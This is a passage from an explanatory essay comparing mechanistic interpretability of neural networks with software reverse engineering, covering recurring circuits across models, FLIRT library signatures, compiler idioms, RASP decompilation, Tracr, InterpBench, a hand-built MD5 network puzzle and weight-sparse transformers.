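Larger models show some regularity at a coarser level. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks of four kinds: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons. Two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Disabling one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 points on tasks of different kinds.

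Tasks that shared more neurons in one model tended to share more in the others. Han and colleagues ranked all pairs of tasks by overlap in each model and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.70. Ignoring ties, two models would put any two pairs of tasks in the same order about 85% of the time. Tasks of the same kind often use similar words, but this similarity did not fully explain the overlap. In GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, the overlap separated only language from everything else.

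Here, the pattern of sharing within each model recurs, but the neurons themselves need not correspond between models. Similarly, two image editors might each use one set of routines for opening and saving pictures and another for drawing menus, without having any functions in common.

### Fine-tuned models and copied weights

Some networks start with the same weights as another network, as when developers fine-tune a copy of a base model on instructions and conversations. Fine-tuning then changes the weights that the base model had learned. Many networks can start from the same base model.

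*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families on prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. A prompt might say that a football player plays basketball, and the model has to follow either the prompt or its memory. The tuned models rejected short false statements far more often, but the same heads did the same jobs in the same layers. Tuning mainly changed how strongly those heads acted. The paper cites earlier results that agree only in part. Fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities, but for arithmetic it changed the connections between parts that remained important.

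*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studied anchoring, the tendency of a number in the prompt to pull a later estimate towards it. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen-7B and Llama-8B shared many of their most important connections. This overlap was only slightly smaller than the overlap between the circuits for high and low numbers within one model.

A comparison of single neurons seems to contradict this. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) selected the 200 most important neurons for each of three tasks in base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B. The base and tuned versions shared only 8–29% of these neurons, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons.

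The figures don't fully support that conclusion. A neuron that drops from 150th place to 250th counts as replaced, even if its weights have barely changed. The overlap is also far above chance. Two random sets of 200 neurons from the last three layers of the Llama model would share fewer than two on average, but the actual sets shared 17 to 39. Still, an analyst can't assume that the most important neurons in the base model are also the most important in its descendant.

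Crosscoders can show which features a tuned model inherited from its base model and which are new. The features usually fall into three distinct groups: those in both models, those only in the base model and those only in the tuned one. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found no such clear division between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one.

Inheritance may also explain a result from Jiralerspong and Bricken. They compared Qwen3-8B with Llama, and a DeepSeek model built on the same base as Qwen3-8B with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. In both Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model, they found features for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The two developers could have trained this behaviour independently, but inheritance from the shared base is a simple explanation.

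For an analyst, the most useful thing a tuned model inherits from its base model is the location of its attention heads. The first head to check for a given job is the one that did it in the base model. In a model of the same design trained from another seed, even an exact counterpart of that head may have a different number or be in a different layer.

Models related by fine-tuning are more like two versions of one program than two programs that use the same library. A library function is a small part of each program, and its instructions stay the same apart from addresses that the linker fills in. A fine-tuned model starts as a copy of the whole original network, and further training can change every weight. Two models trained from separate random starts normally share no copied weights, even if both have learned to do the same thing.

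## Can recurring circuits be recognised the way library code is?

A disassembler can recognise a library function by its instructions. Separately trained networks share no copied weights, so a tool that searches them for a known circuit has to match something other than their weights. Reverse engineers face a milder version of this problem when a compiler rewrites an operation as an idiom or inlines a library function.

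### How IDA names library functions

The disassembler IDA has included FLIRT, a tool for recognising library functions, since 1996, according to its developer, Hex-Rays. The company's *IDA F.L.I.R.T. Technology* describes the method and shows roughly how much reading it saves. A program that only prints "Hello, world!", compiled with one well-known compiler, contained 58 library functions and one function by the programmer. In real programs, about half of the functions came from libraries.

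A FLIRT signature starts with the first 32 bytes of a function. Some of these bytes differ between programs, mostly because they hold the addresses of other functions, which the linker fills in. The signature replaces them with wildcards. If f from the worked example were a library function, its pattern would be:

```
53 48 89 F3 E8 .. .. .. .. 48 01 D8 5B C3
```

The byte 53 is `push rbx`, the next three are `mov rbx, rsi`, and E8 begins the call. The four wildcards stand for the distance to g, which depends on where the linker puts the two functions. The other ten bytes are the same in every program that contains this compiled copy of f.

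Many longer functions begin alike, so the signature also includes a checksum, a short number computed from the bytes starting at the 33rd and ending before the next wildcard. If two functions still look the same, FLIRT compares a later byte at which they differ, or the names of the functions they call. In one library, `strupr`, which converts text to upper case, differs from `strlwr`, which converts it to lower case, only in calling `toupper` instead of `tolower`. IDA may therefore have to identify `toupper` first and return to `strupr` in a second pass.

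Some functions, such as `remove` and `unlink`, remain indistinguishable because they had the same code. Short functions are riskier, because a function that only returns zero would match code that many programmers have written themselves. FLIRT's designers considered a wrong name worse than a missing one, so they left out functions shorter than four bytes unless the function refers to something with a name. They also made a separate signature file for each compiler, and IDA chooses the file by recognising the compiler's start-up code.

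Analysts can also make signatures from their own work. Hex-Rays' *Makesig* describes a plugin that exports the functions an analyst has identified in one version of a program and finds them in the next, as long as the compiler settings have not changed much. Among neural networks, the closest equivalent to the next version of a program is a fine-tuned copy of a base model.

### Idioms and inlined functions

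A compiler idiom, such as a multiplication and a shift in place of a slow division, has no fixed bytes to match. To divide an unsigned 32-bit integer $n$ by 10, a compiler can produce this code:

```
mov  eax, edi
mov  edx, 3435973837
imul rax, rdx
shr  rax, 35
```

Here edi and eax are the lower halves of rdi and rax, and $n$ arrives in edi. The last instruction shifts the product right by 35 bits, which divides it by $2^{35}$ and drops the fraction. The constant is $2^{35}/10 = 3435973836.8$, rounded up, so the result is

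$$\left\lfloor \frac{3435973837\, n}{2^{35}} \right\rfloor = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{10} + \frac{n}{5 \cdot 2^{35}} \right\rfloor .$$

The second term is the error from rounding up. It is less than 1/40 because $n$ is less than $2^{32}$. Since $n/10$ is at least 1/10 below the next whole number, the error never changes the answer. For $n = 1234$, the code computes about 123.400000007 and returns 123.

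A decompiler can reverse the calculation by dividing $2^{35}$ by the constant. The result is just below 10, so the decompiler writes `n / 10`. To recognise other divisions, it needs a pattern of operations with a gap for the constant, because dividing by 7 or 100 uses different numbers and sometimes extra instructions. Abusabha and Hwang explain that experts can write such patterns by hand, or a tool called PIdARCI can generate them by compiling small templates with many constants, compiler versions and optimisation settings, stripping out the details that vary and grouping the results. People still have to derive the rule that recovers the original constant.

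Inlining can remove a library function's code altogether. *Learning to Find Usages of Library Functions in Optimized Binaries* (Ahmed, Devanbu and Sawant, 2021) gives the example of a program that copies the text "/mgmt/" with strcpy. The library version of strcpy works on any string, copying until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end. Because the compiler knew the text, it replaced the call with instructions that write three numbers to memory: 0x6d676d2f, 0x2f74 and 0. The first holds the characters "/mgm", the second holds "t/", and the zero ends the string. A signature made from the library version would not match these instructions, and a different text would have produced different numbers.

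Ahmed and colleagues trained a neural network, FUNCRE, to recognise inlined library functions in Ghidra's decompiled code. For training examples, they compiled open-source programs with a marker for each library call, an assignment to a global array that the compiler does not optimise away. They kept the markers only for calls that Ghidra had missed. FUNCRE processes a function 20 lines at a time and predicts which library functions the compiler inlined there. It locates each inlined call only to the function that contains it.

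FUNCRE found 46% of the calls that Ghidra had missed, and 64% of its reports were correct. Some of the test files came from projects that had also supplied training files. On projects outside the training data, FUNCRE found about the same share of the missed calls, but the share of its reports that were correct fell to 54% overall, and from 63% to 38% at -O3.

The established tools also made many mistakes on this code. Of all the library calls that Hex-Rays reported in the -O3 files from familiar projects, only 43% were correct. Ahmed and colleagues checked ten functions with apparent Hex-Rays errors and found that, in three of them, their own answer key had missed calls inlined from other files. Signatures are therefore dependable for exact copies, but much less so once a compiler has adapted the code to its surroundings.

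### What a network signature has to leave out

A signature for a network has to leave out everything that can change without affecting what the network computes, including the order of the neurons and heads in a layer, the rotation of the residual stream and the coordinates inside each head. The wildcards for f cover four of 14 bytes, but those for a network would cover almost every individual weight, because rotating the residual stream changes nearly all of them.

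The signature therefore has to be based on behaviour, or on combinations of weights in which the arbitrary coordinates cancel. Even then, two networks trained from different seeds will not match exactly, because they do not compute exactly the same function. Matching them needs a similarity threshold, which FLIRT avoids by requiring every byte outside the wildcards to match.

### Scoring heads by their behaviour

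The usual test for induction heads uses the same kind of text as Wang's copying test, $n$ random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens follow no grammar and state no facts, so the model can predict the copy only by looking back at the original. When an induction head reaches a token in the copy, it should attend to the token that came after the same token the first time. If $A_h(i, j)$ is the proportion of attention that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$, its score is

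$$I_h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_h(i,\; i-n+1) .$$

A perfect induction head scores 1. With $n = 50$, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores about 0.014, so a strong induction head is easy to distinguish from it. One run of the model is enough to score every head.

The score measures only where a head attends. Researchers have to check separately whether the head also copies the attended token, by testing whether it makes that token more likely. Random tokens are also very different from ordinary text, where the same head may do something else. Rivière and Trott's results on heads for word meanings showed the danger of relying on one kind of input. Each score also detects only the behaviour it was designed for.

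### Reading a head's function from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, identify what a head does without running the model. Their method, MAPS, follows a head's OV matrix from input tokens to output tokens. In the notation used for the residual stream, with $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the matrix that produces the token scores, it computes

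$$M = W_U \, W_O W_V \, W_E .$$

The entry of $M$ in the row for "Paris" and the column for "France" estimates how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France". $M$ doesn't depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the head and the residual stream, because they cancel.

To test for a relation such as country to capital, MAPS takes a list of known pairs and counts how often the capital is among the highest entries in the country's column. For most relations, it checks the top ten tokens in models with about 50,000 tokens and the top 25 in Llama-3.1, which has about 130,000. A head counts as implementing the relation if it succeeds for at least 15% of the pairs. That is far above the chance rate, which is 0.02% for the top ten of 50,000 tokens. But a head can pass while failing on up to 85% of the pairs, so a match means much less than a match in FLIRT.

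Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations in six models. They compared the scores with the heads' outputs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.95 for most relations when they made each head attend only to the word in question. With normal attention, most correlations changed little, but the one for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. They also tested names of several tokens, and the correlation was about as high as for single tokens, or higher, in 53 of 64 combinations of model, relation and attention setting.

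They then removed the heads that scored highest for a relation and tested whether the model could still answer questions that depend on it. These are some of the accuracies for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | All heads present | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, relation's heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
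| Copying a name | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% | 74% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |

The scores evidently identify heads that matter for these questions, although removing the comparative heads also damaged other tasks. The experiment removed up to 150 heads, so it does not isolate a small unit. Within a model, the scores for one relation ranged from high to low across many heads, and no small group was clearly separate from the rest.

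MAPS recognised all the name-copying and capital heads that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small and medium. It also found 25 more heads in the small model and 46 in the medium model that seemed to do similar work. These may help with related tasks that nobody had examined, or they may be able to copy names but rarely do so.

The method can also work without a list of relations. Elhelo and Geva tested this on 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For each head, they took the 30 tokens that its OV matrix amplified most, listed the five strongest outputs for each token and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads, including a head that mapped "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". People who checked its work agreed with it in 80% of cases about whether there was a pattern.

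MAPS covers only what a head would write after attending to a token, not which token it attends to. An induction head and a mover head can both copy whatever they attend to, so their OV matrices may look alike even though the heads select tokens by different criteria. The method also works poorly in early layers, whose output often serves as input to later layers and does not correspond to particular words.

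### Matching a whole network against a library

Huang and colleagues match a whole transformer, instead of single heads, against a library of known operations. They do this by rewriting it in a dialect of RASP, the programming language modelled on transformers. A variable in this language has a value at every position in the text. (Compilers such as Tracr go the other way, from RASP programs to transformer weights.) A program begins with two variables: `token`, which records the token at each position, and `pos`, which records the position's number. It builds everything else from four operations:

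| Operation | What it does | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `select` | Scores pairs of positions | A head's QK matrix |
| `aggregate` | Turns the scores into proportions with softmax and averages a variable over the positions | The head's attention |
| `element_wise_op` | Applies a function at each position separately | An MLP layer |
| `project` | Turns a variable into scores for the next token | The last matrix |

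The method first translates the network exactly. It applies to transformers like GPT-2, which add a learned position vector to each token's vector instead of using RoPE, so each residual vector starts as a token part plus a position part. A head's score multiplies two such sums, which gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with its own matrix. The token-with-token matrix, $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, is the same table of token-pair scores that exposed the "keep … in bay" bug, so a person can read it directly.

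The translation treats later layers in the same way, with a separate variable for each path that information could have taken through earlier heads. The number of paths grows so quickly with depth that a program of 56 lines for one layer of four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines for four such layers.

The exactness depends on simplifying each LayerNorm, which normally rescales every vector by a different amount. Huang and colleagues use a fixed scale instead, then check whether the network still gives the same answers.

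Gates shorten the program by switching connections off. They are trained to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original. To make this manageable, the training first removes whole groups of lines. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to the same three-line method: count how often each character occurs, use the counts as scores and choose the highest.

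The last step tries replacing the remaining pieces with operations from the library. One stored matrix, `k == q`, selects positions where two variables have the same value. Another, `k == q-1`, selects the position just before the current one. A stored function sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the others to 0. The method keeps a replacement if the program still agrees with the network. If no stored operation fits, the method simplifies the learned matrix as far as it can, and a person has to interpret it.

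In one network trained to copy a list without repeated items, every operation had a match in the library. Apart from special rules for the start and end of the list, the program amounts to this:

```
prev   = the token just before each position
answer = the token at the position where prev equals the current token
output = answer
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6 and the network has just written 14. The program looks for a position whose previous token was 14, finds 23 and writes it next. This is how a previous-token head and an induction head work together, and the method recovered this mechanism without a test designed for induction.

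### When the translation succeeds

Huang and colleagues require the program and network to agree on at least 90% of inputs. This is stricter than requiring 90% agreement on individual tokens, because one wrong token counts as disagreement on the whole input. For a 50-token answer with independent errors, the program would have to match about 99.8% of tokens.

They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and compared them with the programs on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that coped best with the longer inputs. The results depended strongly on how well it coped:

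| Tasks | Networks that handled longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The five failures in the middle column came from networks that needed the real LayerNorm. Failure does not rule out a simple method, because such a network may still follow one that this dialect of RASP cannot express.

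The failures in the last column may occur because a network's answers become erratic on long inputs, and no short program would reproduce erratic answers. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect on the training lengths but failed on the longest inputs. When they compared program and network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. The other three still could not, although their answers at these lengths were almost always right. So a network can do a task well without containing a short program that this method can find.

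The researchers also trained ten networks from different seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent character decompiled to the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections. This is the clearest case of recognising an algorithm across seeds. Networks with different wiring can have the same program because the program does not record which head or layer performs each operation. Decompiling was less strictly linked to accuracy on longer inputs in these tasks. In the task of interleaving several strings, two networks decompiled although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

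These networks had at most four layers and 256 dimensions, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training text is so varied. They suggest that a part of the model might, if it handles a well-defined task.

### Fingerprints from toy models

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda proposed using small networks to find out what to look for in large ones. A researcher would choose a behaviour of a large model and train the simplest possible toy model to do the same thing. After working out how the toy model does it, the researcher would extract a fingerprint and scan the large model for it. Nanda described any match as non-rigorous evidence.

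Induction heads are the best example of a circuit that can be recognised across models. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in two-layer models without MLPs, and a test with repeated random tokens finds heads with the same behaviour in much larger models. But induction is a favourable case, and other circuits may be harder to find this way.

A toy model may not use the same method as the large model. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. They decompiled seven of them and found four different programs. A fingerprint from one of these networks could miss a circuit that uses another program. To reduce this risk, a researcher could train toy models from many seeds and store a fingerprint for each method they learn, much as PIdARCI compiles the same operation under many settings before extracting a pattern.

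False matches become more likely as models grow. Llama-3.1 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads. Suppose ten of them do a certain job, and a fingerprint finds all ten but also wrongly matches 1% of the others. A scan of the model would report about 61 heads, and about five out of six would be wrong.

FLIRT's method of telling `strupr` from `strlwr` could reduce such errors. A head that scores well on repeated random tokens is a stronger candidate for an induction head if its OV matrix copies tokens and its keys read from a previous-token head. Wang's map of GPT-2 small provides evidence of that connection to a previous-token head. Yona similarly combined two weak clues to recognise image decompression.

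An analyst can test a match by removing the head and checking whether the behaviour disappears, but backup heads can make this test misleading. "Interpretability in the Wild", which first described the name circuit in GPT-2 small, reports that when the name movers were switched off, other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. An analyst who removes a correctly identified head may therefore see almost no change and wrongly reject the match. A scan of the weights may also pick out a backup head, which can perform the function but normally doesn't. Removing the matched heads together, as Elhelo and Geva did, helps prevent wrong rejections. To tell whether a matched head is only a backup, the analyst has to measure what each head contributes while the model is running normally.

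Even a confirmed match saves less work in a network than in a binary. Once FLIRT has named `strupr`, the analyst can skip its instructions, because the name covers everything the function does. Elhelo and Geva found additional functions in every previously identified head they examined. An analyst who labels a head as a name mover and skips the rest of it could miss the function relevant to their question.

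## What happens when a network is given conventions on purpose?

Trained networks lack most of the conventions of compiled code, which may be why they are hard to read. Another possible reason is that predicting text is too complicated to describe briefly in any format. One way to find out is to build networks that have conventions and see how much easier they are to read. Researchers have done this with networks built by a compiler, built by hand, and trained under rules that favour separable parts.

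### A compiler for transformers

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the text "xacx", the variables have these values:

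| Position | Token | `is_x` | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | a | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | c | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 1/2 |

Tracr first works out which variables depend on which others and what values each can take. It then translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-built parts. The first line of the program becomes part of an MLP layer, and the other two become an attention head. Tracr places each part in a later layer than the parts whose results it uses. Finally, it gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and fills in the weights.

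The network for this program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, including the tokens, their positions and a constant 1. The remaining two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first MLP layer writes `is_x`, and the second attention layer reads it and writes `frac_prevs`. The other two layers do nothing.

Tracr also has fixed formats for values. A numerical variable takes up one dimension. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. No other variable uses these dimensions, even after the program has finished with them, whereas an ordinary compiler reuses registers and stack space. Anyone with Tracr's labels can read every intermediate result directly from the residual stream.

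### What compression does to the layout

This layout wastes space, so Lindner and colleagues tried compressing it. They added a matrix that projects each layer's output into a smaller residual stream, and used its transpose to convert back whenever a layer reads from the stream. They trained only this matrix, so that the compressed network would match the original's final answer and the output of each of its layers.

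The program for counting "x" worked essentially as well with six dimensions as with 14. In a version with eight, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for "x" mostly kept separate directions. The dimensions for other letters disappeared because the task doesn't need them. The position values had overlapping directions, which is superposition, as in the toy models. The overlap causes little interference here because a token has only one position.

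Compression changed a sorting program more. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each item's place in the sorted list. Tracr had stored third place out of four, for example, as (0, 0, 1, 0). The compressed network seemed to store each place as a single number instead, so the compiler's labels no longer described the variable correctly. Training had dropped a fixed format even though the original layers were still in place and the loss penalised any departure from their outputs, two constraints that ordinary training doesn't have.

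### Turning compiled weights back into code

A compiler can also produce training data for a decompiler. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them with Tracr. They then trained a transformer to recover each program from its compiled weights. The transformer reads each weight matrix as one token, labeled with its type and location, and writes the program one piece at a time.

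They tested the model on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it continued from its own earlier output, as it would have to in practice. In the other, it received the correct beginning of the program at every step.

| Result | Continuing its own output | Continuing the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 26% | 30% |
| Compiles | 91% | 60% |
| Computes the same function as the original | 73% | 41% |

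The model did better with its own output on the last two measures, probably because the same program can be written in several ways. If the text it receives defines two variables in the opposite order from the one the model would have used, the model's next line may not fit.

Redundancy in the dataset makes the 73% less impressive. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 inputs, so many different answers can count as correct. About 5% were exact duplicates, so some test programs may also have been in the training set.

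There is also little reason to expect the same success on trained networks. Tracr uses the same layout every time, so a pattern in a matrix reliably indicates a particular operation, but ordinary training has no fixed layout. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that trained weights are dense and unstructured, while Tracr's are mostly zero. Their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, a ratio that would be impractical for a large language model.

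They suggest using compressed Tracr networks next, because their weights are more realistic. But the sorting example shows that the original program may no longer be the right answer after compression. Huang and colleagues avoided the need for such answers by translating small trained transformers directly.

### Known circuits in realistic weights

Tracr sets both where each step of a computation happens and the format of its result. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, fixed the location but left the format to training. They assigned each working part of a Tracr network to a head or MLP layer at the same depth in a new transformer, and assigned nothing to the remaining heads. They then trained the new network to meet three requirements, which the program for counting "x" can illustrate.

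Suppose the Tracr network processes "xacx", but the researchers replace its values of `is_x` with those from "axxx", which are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The answer at the last position changes from 1/2 to 3/4.

- **Assigned parts:** the same replacement in the new network's first MLP layer must also change its answer to 3/4.
- **Unassigned parts:** replacing the output of a head with no job must leave the answer at 1/2.
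- **Normal operation:** without any replacement, the network must give the right answer.

An earlier version of the method lacked the second requirement and produced networks in which the assigned parts behaved correctly but other parts also affected the answer.

InterpBench contains 86 networks: 85 come from Tracr programs, and one performs a simplified version of the name task. In the network for counting "x", the weights Gupta and colleagues examined had almost the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network. InterpBench's circuits also seemed harder to find than those in Tracr's own networks.

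Because the correct circuits are known, researchers can use these networks to compare tools, much as Pang and colleagues used compiler records to test function detectors. On InterpBench, ACDC clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, another automatic method for finding circuits. The two had performed about equally well in an earlier comparison based largely on circuits people had worked out by hand.

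The networks still differ from language models in important ways. Each one runs a single small algorithm, so different tasks don't compete for space. Their gradients are also unusually small, which may put some tools at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the intended circuits may not be entirely accurate. When they set the outputs of unassigned parts to zero, the networks' answers sometimes changed, although zeroing is an unreliable test because it can push a network into states it never normally reaches.

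Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used the technique to test whether two networks with different weights run the same algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first and two count its items. They made 100 variants of each program and compared sets of networks using a score that is near 1 if internal vectors alone can't distinguish the two sets. The score was high for variants of the same program, averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The algorithm therefore remained detectable without a fixed format. However, the training had forced variants of one program to compute the same intermediate values, which ordinary training doesn't do.

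### The Jane Street puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street published all the weights of a hand-designed network as a public puzzle and asked people to work out what the network did. It takes a text and outputs 0 for almost any input. The firm's account follows one solver, a university student named Alex.

Alex saw at once that nobody had trained this network, because all its weights were integers. The last two layers also had three repeated sections. The biases of the second-last layer contained the same 16 numbers three times, shifted by one each time. He worked out that these layers compared 16 bytes with 16 stored values. For a byte $v$ and a stored value $x$, they compute

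$$\text{ReLU}(v-x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(v-x) + \text{ReLU}(v-x+1) ,$$

which is 1 if $v = x$ and 0 for any other whole number. If $x$ is 7, for example, a byte of 7 gives $0 - 0 + 1 = 1$, and a byte of 9 gives $1 - 4 + 3 = 0$. The last layer adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is 1 only if every byte matches.

This was much like recognising a compiler idiom, but the rest of the network was harder. Alex traced connections for hours without finding a part he could understand. Many neurons only copied a value from one layer to the next. He merged these and other redundant neurons, reducing the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. He then gave the problem to general-purpose solvers, which search for an input that produces a given output. They couldn't find one, even after further simplification.

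Alex made progress by asking what a puzzle designer would have built. A function that defeats such solvers might be a hash function, which turns a text into a fixed-length number and is designed to be hard to reverse. The layer widths supported this guess, because they followed a pattern that repeated 32 times, and common hash functions also repeat similar steps. He ran texts through the network and compared the values reaching the second-last layer with the outputs of several hash functions. The values matched the outputs of MD5, a widely known hash function.

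The 16 stored values were therefore the MD5 hash of the answer. Alex eventually found the answer, two English words, by trying combinations from a large word list.

Before that, he had used his knowledge of MD5 to understand the network in detail. He recorded the values of each variable in an ordinary MD5 program and searched the network for neurons with the same values. This let him trace an unintended bug. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network stored the length incorrectly. A length of 384 bits should become the bytes 128, 1, 0 and 0 (128 + 256 = 384), but the network stored 384, 0, 0 and 0.

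Regular structure helped Alex identify the comparison at the end and suspect a hash function, but he couldn't read the algorithm from the weights. He had to guess that it was MD5 and check the guess against the network's outputs. The check worked because MD5 has an exact public definition, but most of what a language model computes has none. Even a network with exact weights and repeated blocks can be very hard to understand if its computation is complicated.

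### Training with most weights set to zero

Nobody can write a whole language model by hand, so a readable one has to come from training. Some ordinary training choices already make networks more regular. AdamW, for example, makes attention heads more similar across seeds. Other methods impose stricter rules. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how Friedman and colleagues trained transformers under constraints that allowed the result to be converted into a readable program.

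In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a simpler rule that most weights must be zero. They trained models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

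The rule makes some coordinate systems for the residual stream better than others. Suppose a neuron reads only the first of two coordinates, with weights (1, 0). If the stream rotates by 45 degrees, the neuron needs weights of about (0.71, 0.71) to do the same job, so it uses two nonzero weights instead of one. The rule therefore favors giving each concept its own coordinate, though, as with Adam, it doesn't favor any particular coordinate for a given concept.

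Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else in the model fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same loss on the training text.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where that output determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in total, including the nine it uses, so an analyst might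 be able to find it without knowing the task in advance.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It has seven nodes and four connections, and it estimates nesting depth by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far. If each open bracket counts as 1, one bracket among ten tokens gives 0.1 and two give 0.2. But two brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list can look like a flat one. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests they use a related method. This circuit would be harder to find without knowing the task, because its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

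Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described scale and the amount of computation required as open problems.

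For this reason, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, with linear maps that convert between their internal vectors at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted the change into the dense model's coordinates. This made the dense model much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

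### Do the small circuits explain the models?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the search method could find circuits that the full model wasn't using.

In one test, the circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, which makes no sense as English. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for predicting "he" or "she". In another test, the circuit had to predict "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. During the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using only the second name and predicting the pronoun for the other gender. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many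 of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong.

These results are a problem for the search method, but not necessarily for sparse training. Drori also set the removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but they would have been much larger, with about 100 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and tested single weights. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most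 25%. It also had to hold up on new text. These are the shares of nonzero MLP weights with such a rule:

| Model | Share of sampled weights |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories make the fairest comparison because they share a design. Sparsity helped, but about 90% of the sparse model's remaining weights had no short description that passed the test. A rule also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

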